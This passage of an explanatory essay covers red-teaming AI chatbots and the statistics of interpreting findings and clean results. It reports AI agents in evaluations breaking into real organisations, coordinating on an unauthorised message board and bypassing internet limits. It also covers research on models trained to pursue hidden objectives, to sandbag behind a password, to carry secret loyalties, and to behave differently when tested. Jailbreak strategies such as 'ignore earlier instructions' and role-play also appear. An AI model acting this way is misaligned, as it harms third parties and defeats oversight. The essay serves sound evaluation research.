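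| Give the user control of a fictitious company's network | 1,378 |
| Give false information about citizens' rights | 275 |
| Treat a minority and a majority inconsistently | 191 |

The challenge about citizens' rights asked for false information that might change how someone votes, files taxes or organises a criminal defence. It was perhaps the closest to the council's chatbot, and it attracted 1.6% of the conversations. Participants had to be able to check the error on Wikipedia, which takes time, and the three top scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500. (The order in which the challenges appeared on the screen may also have affected people's choices.)

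ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that telling a chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions failed all 580 times. Asking a question with a mistake in it worked much better, and this was the contest's most useful result even though it wasn't one of the challenges. When one participant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, a chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer.

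OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary, in which they conclude that users may steer a chatbot into a wrong answer without meaning to. The summary lists role-play among the successful strategies, but ITPro Today reports that chatbots mostly resisted familiar versions, such as pretending to be a kindly grandmother.

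Crowds are very good at reaching a goal that somebody has set. In one public competition described by NIST, the US standards agency, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, models that can use tools and carry out tasks. They succeeded at least once against each of the 13 leading models. But the hardest defences stop most people. In a ten-day contest with 217 active players, about 98% solved the first task and 34% the last (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025, *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*).

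### What automated testers add

A program can try far more attacks than a crowd of people can. Early programs mostly worked through a fixed list of prompts. Newer ones use a language model as the attacker, which reads each answer and changes its approach. Microsoft's PyRIT, for example, can encode a request in different ways, hold a conversation over several turns and score the result. An automated tester could play Maria a thousand times with different hours, children and rents, so the seventh step would take very little effort.

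Somebody still has to specify what the tester should look for. PyRIT's users start with an adversarial goal, and nobody would set "discourage Maria" as a goal before suspecting the problem. An automated judge trained to recognise insults and dangerous instructions would give the chatbot's reply the highest score.

A CSET researcher examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model. More than half of those 18 used AI judges. None had built-in support for human scoring, and the documentation didn't discuss how reliable the AI scores were. The researcher also thinks that generative AI struggles with creativity, which a red team needs. That opinion may soon be outdated, because the models that act as testers keep improving.

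The agents of 2025 and 2026 can act as well as talk, which is the most promising thing they add to red-teaming. An agent could read the council's rules, fill in a test application and compare the decision with what the chatbot had said. It might then come across an eligible household that the chatbot had discouraged from applying, even if nobody had asked it to look for one. The agent would still have to recognise this as a harm, and a person would have to decide whether the agent was right.

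### Time, money and distress

Ofcom estimated that its hypothetical exercise on eating-disorder content would take 143 person-days for a company doing this for the first time, with 10,000 prompts and automated scoring. The estimate doesn't include computing or fixing whatever the team finds. According to press reports that Ofcom cites, OpenAI's experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4 and received about $100 an hour. For 50 experts, that would be between $50,000 and $200,000. OpenAI can easily afford this. A council might not be able to, but two days with a benefits adviser would cost it very little.

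The work can also upset the people who do it, because they may have to think like an abuser and then read what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm, especially to testers from marginalised groups, who may spend the day reading insults about themselves. Gillespie and colleagues compare the job with content moderation, where companies overlooked workers' well-being for too long. They also point out that an employee may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request.

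Anthropic had a better experience in 2022. It warned workers about what they might see and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they had a shared chat group for support. In a survey, they generally reported little negative emotion, and some said the work was fun. This is encouraging, but the survey was optional and came after ten tasks, so anyone who had already quit in distress wouldn't have answered it.

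Other companies have taken simpler precautions. Snap and HackerOne blurred explicit images until a tester chose to see them, and Microsoft wants its testers to be able to stop when they need to. One of Ofcom's interviewees said people often reach "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content, so rest also helps accuracy.

### Tests that do harm

Some tests are illegal. In Britain, for example, it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, so a company can't test directly whether its model will produce them. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, suggests testing separately whether the model can produce pornography and whether it can depict a child. If it can do both, it can probably combine them.

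Publishing a successful attack can help criminals copy it. Ganguli and colleagues knew that someone could use their dataset to train a more harmful model, but released it because they expected the benefits to outweigh that risk. The council's team should avoid testing a discouraging chatbot on real claimants, because some of them might lose money.

AI agents can cause damage that their testers never intended. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

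Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of which had taken place months earlier, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Both companies responded partly by stopping work. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. In September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would also pause evaluations in which its most capable models use tools, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

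Pausing prevents further accidents but delays the search for other dangers. Before restarting, evaluators could apply the third step to their own test by writing down what is supposed to keep the agents inside and having someone try to get out.

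## What a red-team finding proves

The benefits adviser has a transcript in which the council's chatbot talks an eligible care worker out of applying for help with her rent. She shows it to the manager responsible, who replies that the chatbot passed all ten checks and that this is only one conversation. Both of them are right. People who report a red-team finding often run together four claims:

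- It happened once.
- Testers can make it happen again.
- It happens often when real people use the system.
- It does serious damage.

A red-team transcript proves that the failure happened once, and repeating the test can prove that testers can reproduce it. Establishing how often the failure happens or how much damage it does requires evidence that the test can't provide.

### What the council knows about its chatbot

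A single transcript is stronger evidence than the manager thinks. If the developer promised that the chatbot would never discourage an eligible resident, one transcript of it doing so disproves the promise. The adviser only has to show that the transcript is genuine and that the resident in it qualifies, and identify which version of the chatbot produced it.

The team ran 1,000 test conversations, 25 for each of 40 eligible households, and the chatbot gave discouraging answers in 430 of them. That is too many to be a fluke, but very different patterns could produce the same total. The chatbot might have discouraged 17 households every time, an eighteenth five times, and the other 22 never. Or it might have discouraged every household about 11 times in 25. The first pattern would suggest a specific fault, perhaps in how the chatbot handles changing hours, and the second would suggest that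 it is too cautious with everybody. The team should therefore report the results for each household.

A real fault can also fail to reappear. If the chatbot gives a certain bad answer 1% of the time, there is about a 78% chance that 25 more tries won't produce it again.

The council can't infer from the 43% how often this happens to residents. The team made up the households, all of which qualify, whereas some real users don't qualify and the chatbot should tell them so. Suppose the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a month. If 30% of them are with eligible people who are deciding whether to apply, and the 43% holds for these people, the chatbot discourages them in 2,580 conversations a month. If the share is 5%, the figure is 430. Schwartz and colleagues say red-teaming has an advantage over fixed benchmarks because it can simulate real use. But the council can't learn from a simulation how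 common each situation is. For that, it would need a random sample of real conversations and an adviser to work out who qualified, and many of the conversations wouldn't contain enough information to tell.

Some of the people it discourages will apply anyway because a friend or a housing officer tells them to. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, illustrates the general point for public chatbots with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes, and adding slices makes it less likely that a risk gets through all of them and harms somebody.

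People who do give up may lose a lot. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) quotes an expert who says that wrongly finding someone ineligible can be "devastating" for a family. People may then go months without payments. Those are official refusals. A discouraged resident can still apply, but unlike someone who was refused, she has no decision to appeal and may never learn that she was entitled to anything. The council could phone 200 eligible people whom the chatbot discouraged and ask whether they applied. It should also phone some whom the chatbot encouraged, because a few people in either group would never have applied, whatever it said.

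Whether the council should wait for all this evidence depends on how risky the repair is. A landlord who hears about the scooter can have it moved the same afternoon, without finding out how often such batteries catch fire. The council's repair is riskier because it could bring back the mistaken claims the developer was trying to prevent, so it's worth finding out how many residents are on each side.

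### When two rates can be compared

The council's team also compared two versions of its chatbot. One discouraged eligible households 43% of the time and the other 12%. AI companies and researchers similarly compare attack success rates to argue that a new model is safer than an old one or that one attack method works better than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by researchers at Microsoft, argues that the rates often don't support these conclusions.

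The paper compares red-team results to those of a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the usual one, that is a fact about the patients in the trial. Calling the new treatment better is a claim about future patients, and it also assumes that three-year survival is what matters, rather than side effects or cost. Likewise, two attack success rates describe two sets of tests, but a buyer wants to know how the systems will behave when other people attack them.

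The researchers give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients it had. *Measurement validity* means that each reported rate soundly measures the quantity it is supposed to represent. A trial would fail this condition if the hospital's records listed some dead patients as living.

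A larger sample can't repair either failure, because it reduces only the part of the error that comes from chance.

### Many tries against one

An attack success rate is the share of goals that testers reach, not the share of attacks that work, so it depends on how many tries they allow for each goal.

The paper's main example is a study by Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported that their method reached 89% of its goals on a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, while a rival method reached 31%. The 89% figure was based on the most promising of 392 answers for each goal, whereas the 31% figure was based on a single final answer.

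To see how much this matters, suppose that each try has a 1% chance of success and that the tries are independent. A single try fails with probability 0.99, so all 392 fail with probability 0.99^392, which is about 0.02. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

The same model would score 1% on a test that allows one try and 98% on a test that allows 392. Both figures are correct. The 98% rate is relevant to a criminal who can keep trying all night, but a resident like Maria asks once, so the council should use the single-try rate. Comparing a single-try rate for one system with a best-of-392 rate for another shows almost nothing about which is safer.

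Sampling extra answers makes sense when the aim is to find faults. Ganguli and colleagues showed Anthropic's crowdworkers two answers to choose from at every turn, which gave them two chances per turn to catch a harmful one. But a success rate measured this way would not be comparable with one from an ordinary chat, where the user sees one answer per turn.

The Microsoft researchers also ran their own tests on two sizes of Llama 2. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests at each of 49 settings, most of which add some randomness to the answers. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The best-of-49 rate rose as the answers became more varied.

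Two extreme cases show how much the gap between the single-try and best-of-49 success rates can vary. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, both rates are 20%. If every request succeeds one time in five, the single-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. The real results fell between these cases. The council's 430 conversations have the same ambiguity.

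In another study the paper discusses, Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, giving each about 50 tries per goal but giving plain requests only one. When the Microsoft researchers also gave plain requests 50 tries, with the model set to produce very random output, the requests succeeded 83% of the time on Llama 2. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but much of the methods' apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

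Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models people use now. The lesson about counting tries applies to any model whose answers vary, but it's hard to apply after the fact. The researchers found that studies often don't explain how they calculated their rates, and that nobody can recalculate them without a detailed record of every attempt.

### Questions and judges

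Even when two systems get the same number of tries, the requests used to test them may not measure what they are supposed to. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to break AI companies' rules. One asked for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. There is nothing wrong with answering that, but an answer still counts as a successful attack.

The Microsoft researchers compared the ten requests about political activity with OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. Several requests only asked whether the model *could* do something. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that the models were especially weak there. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence of danger.

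It's also risky to compare failure rates across kinds of harm. If a model fails more often on adult content than on crime, the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

Then somebody has to mark the answers. Let *a* be the true share of answers that are harmful. The judge flags some share of the harmful answers, called the true positive rate (TPR), and some share of the harmless ones, called the false positive rate (FPR). Correctly flagged answers therefore make up TPR × *a* of the total. Harmless answers make up 1 − *a*, so wrongly flagged ones add FPR × (1 − *a*). The rate that the team should expect to report is the sum:

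expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

The paper imagines two systems that give a harmful answer exactly half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The reported rates can still differ, as these error rates show:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harm (*a*) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmful answers flagged (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Harmless answers flagged (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
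| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected reported rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks much more dangerous, although the two are equally bad. The judge is stricter with B, so it flags a larger share of both harmful and harmless answers. Even if a company published its judge's accuracy for each system, those figures would not alert readers to the problem.

In practice, the choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. The paper cites an earlier study that used two judges to score the same attack method on two of Anthropic's models. The rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

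Judge error distorts the measured rate most when the harm is rare. Suppose that 1% of answers are harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. On average, it will flag 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or nearly 6%, of all answers. That is almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged answers are harmless. Somebody needs to read the flagged answers before the team reports them as harmful.

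If the team knows its judge's error rates, it can turn the formula round:

*a* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a program marked the council's conversations, and the adviser rereads a sample and finds that the program catches 90% of the discouraging answers but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Correcting for these errors lowers the new version's rate only slightly, from 43% to about 41%, but lowers the old version's from 12% to 2.5%. The new version would then be about 16 times as likely to discourage an eligible household, compared with three or four times using the reported rates. The 2.5% is very sensitive to the false positive rate, since a rate of 12% instead of 10% would reduce it to zero. The adviser should also check the program separately on each version, because it may mark one more strictly than the other.

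### Findings that need no rate

The Microsoft researchers qualify their argument by noting that much red-teaming is meant as a kind of "existence proof". It shows that a harm is possible, perhaps one that nobody had considered, without trying to measure how often it occurs. Microsoft's working demonstration of a spoken scam was a finding of this kind, and a percentage would not have strengthened it.

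It would be unfair to criticize such an exercise for using an unrepresentative sample. The adviser's first trial, with five discouraging answers in eight cases, was a good reason to investigate. She would have been wrong to announce that the chatbot fails 63% of eligible people, and the manager would have been just as wrong to dismiss the five cases because there were only five.

An existence proof needs an example that other people can examine. The manager may deny that discouraging Maria was harmful, but he can't deny what the chatbot wrote, and he can ask it the same question himself. A red team that acts as devil's advocate often has no such example, only a more worrying interpretation of the same evidence everybody else has.

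### The false alarm of 1976

In 1976, the CIA gave outside experts its classified evidence on Soviet forces and asked them for a competing assessment. The experts worked in three panels, on air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet aims. The panel on aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became the best known, and "Team B" can refer to either that panel or the whole exercise.

The CIA's critics had good reason to ask for a review. *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's retrospective study of its work on the Soviet Union, reports that the official 1964 estimate predicted 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970. The actual number was 1,371. Estimates in the next few years were also too low.

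Team B argued that the CIA had also misread Soviet intentions. According to the text in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), the team objected that the estimates treated deterring a nuclear war and preparing to fight one as alternatives. Team B thought the Soviets saw them as complementary and might seriously believe they could fight and win a nuclear war. It called the CIA's approach "a grave and dangerous flaw".

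Soviet records have since made it possible to check some of the claims about weapons. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used these records to compare American estimates of missile accuracy with the Soviet Union's own figures. Accuracy is usually measured as the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land, so a smaller radius means a more accurate missile. American agencies had estimated a radius of about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads. After Team B challenged this estimate, they generally assumed about 400 metres. The Soviet figures were 650 to 700 metres, so the CIA had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy and the revision increased the error.

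The change was small in itself, as Podvig notes, but it combined with other errors. In 1981, American intelligence reported that a well-executed Soviet strike could be expected to destroy 75 to 80% of the silos that held Minuteman missiles, a large part of the US nuclear force. By his calculation, the Soviet Union had barely reached that ability by 1991. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union probably never tried to acquire a force that could win by striking first.

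Team B also predicted that the Soviets would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had 235, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*. The CIA had argued that the Backfire was best suited to targets nearer the Soviet Union than America, and the Soviets eventually used it that way.

Team B still has defenders. Pipes (1986) wrote *Team B* to correct what he called the myth about it. He accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. In 2003 he said that his panel had addressed only whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from America's, and that later evidence had completely vindicated its answer. Derek Leebaert, a professor of government at Georgetown University, concedes that the report contained mistakes but thinks Russian sources show it was right on the key issues.

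The defenders have a point. *Watching the Bear* itself blames mirror-imaging for some of the CIA's errors, though not the ones its critics had in mind. History News Network also describes a study, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, which found that American analysts exaggerated the Soviets' aggressive intentions, while American officials played down the chance that the Soviets would strike first in a crisis if they expected an attack.

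Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, reconciles the two sides most convincingly. Soviet plans for fighting a war, if one came, were clearly offensive, and almost nobody disputed this. But there was much more evidence that Soviet leaders would do almost anything to avoid a nuclear war than that they wanted one. Team B had good evidence about the plans but drew too strong a conclusion about the aims. A red team makes a similar mistake if it shows that a chatbot can give a dangerous answer and then reports that the chatbot often does.

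The choice of members made the conclusion even less informative. Paul Warnke, an arms-control official under President Carter, complained that everyone on the panel had made a career of viewing the Soviet threat with alarm. Suppose such a panel would report a grave threat with 95% probability if there were one, and with 90% probability if there weren't. A reader who put the chance of a grave threat at 50% before seeing the report should then raise it only to about 51%. The members' alarm is therefore very weak evidence of a threat, though their arguments might still persuade a reader. Bias matters less with the chatbot transcript, because the manager can repeat the test without trusting the adviser.

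False alarms can also be expensive. The supposed vulnerability of American missiles helped to justify new weapons, including the MX missile, and later a missile-defence programme. Team B wasn't solely responsible, since Air Force intelligence had been arguing much the same about Soviet aims since about 1960. But the people who paid for the weapons had no quick way to check the claim, and outside researchers didn't see the Soviet test results for some thirty years. The council, by contrast, can find out within a few weeks whether the residents its chatbot discouraged went on to apply.

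## What it means when a red team finds nothing

Suppose the council repairs its chatbot and hires a red team, which tests it for two weeks before the relaunch and finds nothing serious. The manager wants to announce that the chatbot is safe, but the benefits adviser suspects that the team missed something. Who is closer to the truth depends on how likely a serious flaw was before the search and how likely this team was to find it.

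### What a clean result rules out

Let *p* be the probability, before the exercise, that the chatbot has a serious flaw, and let *d* be the detection probability. The chatbot may have a flaw that the team finds, with probability *pd*, or a flaw that the team misses, with probability *p*(1 − *d*). Or it may have no serious flaw, with probability 1 − *p*. A clean result rules out only a flaw that the team would have found, so the probability that a flaw remains is

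*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. If the adviser starts with *p* = 0.3 and thinks the team had an even chance of finding a flaw (*d* = 0.5), she should end at 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. If *d* was 0.9, she should end at about 0.04. If the team had no chance of finding the flaw, she should stay at 0.3, even if the team searched for a year.

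A team has a different *d* for each kind of flaw. Say there is a 20% chance that the chatbot leaks personal details and, separately, a 10% chance that it still discourages people like Maria. A team of security experts might have a 90% chance of finding the leak if it exists, but only a 10% chance of noticing the discouragement. If they find nothing, the probability of a leak falls from 20% to about 2%, while the probability of discouragement falls only from 10% to about 9%. The manager can reasonably announce that the chatbot probably doesn't leak personal details.

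Hiring a second team helps if it looks in different places. Suppose the adviser initially put the probability of a flaw at 0.3, and each team has an even chance of finding it. If the teams' chances are independent, both will miss the flaw a quarter of the time, and two clean results lower her estimate to about 0.10. If the second team would miss everything the first one missed, its clean result leaves her estimate at 0.18, where it stood after the first test. If it would catch one in ten of the flaws the first team missed, her estimate falls to 0.16. Two security firms that recruit from the same courses and use the same software are probably closer to this last case than to independence. The council would do better to spend the second fee on hiring a few claimants as testers.

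It's also worth checking how a clean result was scored. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, warns that testing programs routinely count an attempt as a failed attack when they can't score it, for example because the program hit an error or the model partly complied. If four attacks out of 1,000 succeed and the judge can't score any of those four answers, the report will show no successes.

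### Searching for planted flaws

Ordinary red-teaming can't measure *d*, because nobody knows what the team missed. Researchers instead estimate *d* by planting a flaw and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. This is encouraging for teams with full access, but four teams and one flaw are far too few to show how often such teams would succeed.

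*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the group could mislead the investigators by giving any of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

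The investigators, a team of three or four, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one model out of five correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbaggers, so the only model they cleared was the other sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer was enough to restore its hidden ability, but the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made them look suspicious.

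The other group had built these models to fool the investigators, which may make them harder to catch than a model with an accidental flaw. Taylor and colleagues also point out that one team of investigators and ten models, including those from a practice round, can't provide a general detection rate.

The formula above assumes that the team never reports a flaw that isn't there. If the team wrongly flags a share *f* of sound systems, the 1 − *p* in the formula becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). When *f* equals *d*, the team clears sound and flawed systems equally often, so a clean result is no evidence that a system is sound.

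*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tests an AI agent that tries to tell whether somebody has trained a model to be harmful. It reports how often the agent missed harmful models and how often it flagged harmless ones. The table shows how many harmful models the agent caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. The last column uses Bayes' rule to update an initial 30% suspicion that a model is harmful.

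| What the agent could do | Harmful models caught | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Run a benchmark | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| Use every available tool | 56.2% | 15.9% |

A clean result from an agent that could only ask questions is almost no evidence that harms are absent here. More tools didn't always help, as an agent with every tool except the ability to run its own code caught only 4.2%.

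Other experiments suggest that access matters more than effort. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested programs that detect when language models lie. A detector with access to one layer of the model's internal activity, trained on 100 transcripts, did slightly better than one trained on 3,000 transcripts without that access. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), standard tests from outside the model never revealed a planted loyalty until the auditors knew whom it served, and only occasionally after that.

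These rates apply to flaws that researchers thought of planting. An unlisted harm may be one that nobody would have thought to plant, and nobody has measured how often red teams find those. People in such a game also have more reason to suspect a flaw than a team that has already tested several chatbots that year and found nothing.

Even so, the council could learn a lot from a small version of the game. It could ask the developer to hide ten flaws in a copy of the chatbot and see how many the team finds. Finding eight would suggest a *d* of about 0.8 for flaws like those, although with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.97. If both missed flaws were polite, discouraging answers, the council would know to hire someone who can spot such answers.

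### Three thousand clean conversations

The council does not need to estimate *d* for a whole search if it tests a random sample of real conversations. Suppose the chatbot fails in a share *r* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So after *n* random trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

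Three thousand conversations without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. At 20,000 conversations a month, the chatbot could be failing 20 residents. The council might accept that rate for broken links, but probably not for errors that cost residents their rent.

The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conversations the chatbot will have, and that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

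Red-teaming breaks the first assumption because the testers choose what to try. If they make 3,000 attempts to extract personal details and all fail, leaks in ordinary use are probably much rarer than 1 in 1,000, since few residents try that hard. But if none of the testers asked about irregular working hours, the 3,000 attempts are no evidence about Maria. The attempts aren't independent either. When one of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused a template for one group of people after another, fifty of those attacks were closer to one trial than to fifty. The rule of three therefore doesn't work with the number of attempts in a red-team report.

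### One in a million

A failure that happens once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 random tests, because

1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.01.

If the company then releases the product, the failure should happen about ten times in ten million conversations. ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, must reach ten million conversations within a few hours. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that behaviour developers never saw during testing is likely to become prominent after release.

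Testers would need about three million random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing this failure at least once. A large AI company can generate that many automatically, but a council can't afford to.

The software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked out in 1993 how severely this limits testing. They considered systems such as aircraft controls, where the target can be less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

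They also used Bayes' rule to work out how far a clean record predicts the future. For somebody who starts out with no idea of the failure rate, the chance of *t* more hours without a failure, after *x* clean ones, is

*x* / (*x* + *t*).

When *t* equals *x*, this probability is one half. Similarly, after 10,000 clean conversations, there is only an even chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean, and about one chance in 1,000 that the next ten million will be.

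That starting point is very pessimistic, because it gives no weight to the possibility that the flaw doesn't exist. Sometimes there is good reason to think it doesn't. If the council's chatbot has no connection to the payment system, it can't cancel anybody's payments, and three million tests would add nothing. This confidence comes from knowing how the council built the service. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that most of the evidence for a claim of extreme reliability must come from somewhere other than testing.

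### Forecasts from near misses

An ordinary test records whether an answer was harmful, but not how likely a harmful answer was. If a model refuses a dangerous request but would comply once in 10,000 tries, the test was a near miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses near misses to predict failures that testing hasn't yet produced.

Testers first measure each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. They can do this by asking the question many times or, with less computation, by reading off the probability the model assigns to particular words. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they try more questions.

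To illustrate the forecast, suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. With ten times as many questions, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase. The worst question in 10,000 should then be at about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 at about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60. A developer who had tested only 1,000 questions and never seen a harmful answer would have good reason to expect one soon after release.

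The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they falsely reassure people. Across all the settings they tried, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

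A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is still useful to know whether to expect one failure or a thousand. The bigger problem is that the forecast assumes people will ask the same sort of questions after release as during testing. Criminals change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a product. The researchers also had to decide beforehand what to measure, such as whether an answer about chlorine gas included the word "bleach". The method can therefore warn only of rare harms that somebody has already listed.

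A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), describes a way to make such estimates for a given question with 5% of the samples that plain repetition needs. The method makes harmful answers artificially common and then corrects for the increase. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which estimated the rate of one severe behaviour in 12 models, found that the results varied substantially with the choice of prompts, so the accuracy of a forecast depends on how well testers guess what people will ask.

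### Flaws seen only once

Ecologists can estimate how many species they have missed without knowing which ones. If a biologist trapping insects in a rain forest has caught many species exactly once, there are probably many others she hasn't caught at all. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this idea to automatic software testing, with errors and other program behaviours in place of insect species.

If *n* tests reveal *f*₁ kinds of behaviour exactly once each, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about *f*₁/*n*. This is called the Good-Turing estimate. To see why it works, suppose that in 10,000 conversations with a chatbot, 20 kinds of failure each occur once. Each of those 20 conversations revealed a kind of failure that the other 9,999 didn't, so the next conversation has about a 0.2% chance of revealing another new kind.

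The estimate is most useful when testers have already found and repaired some failures, because the rule of three no longer applies then. If testers have found no errors, Böhme counts kinds of program behaviour instead, and the estimate becomes an upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes an error.

Böhme cites an older argument by Hamlet and Taylor that however many tests a program passes, they don't justify any confidence that it has no errors. The Good-Turing estimate is consistent with this argument because it concerns only what the next test of the same sort is likely to find. It also leaves out errors that the testing tool can't reach or can't recognise.

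The estimate goes wrong if the tester learns from earlier results, because the chance of finding each kind of error then changes during the search. In Böhme's experiments on six programs, the resulting inaccuracy shrank as the number of tests grew. Nobody has shown the same for human red-teamers. They change direction far more sharply than a program does, because a good red-teamer who finds a weakness will spend the rest of the day on it.

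In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt the approach to AI and fix another problem, which is deciding when to stop testing. A developer who recalculates the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Their method gives a limit that remains valid whenever the developer stops.

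In a test on records of real sessions with AI coding agents, the method needed an average of about 3,000 sessions to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind of failure. That is a lot of work for a modest assurance, though the result depends on how finely one divides the failures, and this test divided them into 538 kinds. A version that used a cheap AI judge and audited only some of its decisions needed about 900 carefully checked labels, but nearly 9,000 sessions.

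The developer can test some tasks more often than they occur in real use, as long as it knows how much more often. If it doubles the share of questions about irregular hours, it can count each failure on those questions as half a failure. A red-teamer who has a clever idea can't say how much more likely the idea made her to ask a particular question, so the developer can't weight the failures she finds in the same way.

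### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. But an AI model may behave more carefully if it recognizes that it is being tested, and developers now have reason to worry about this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*.

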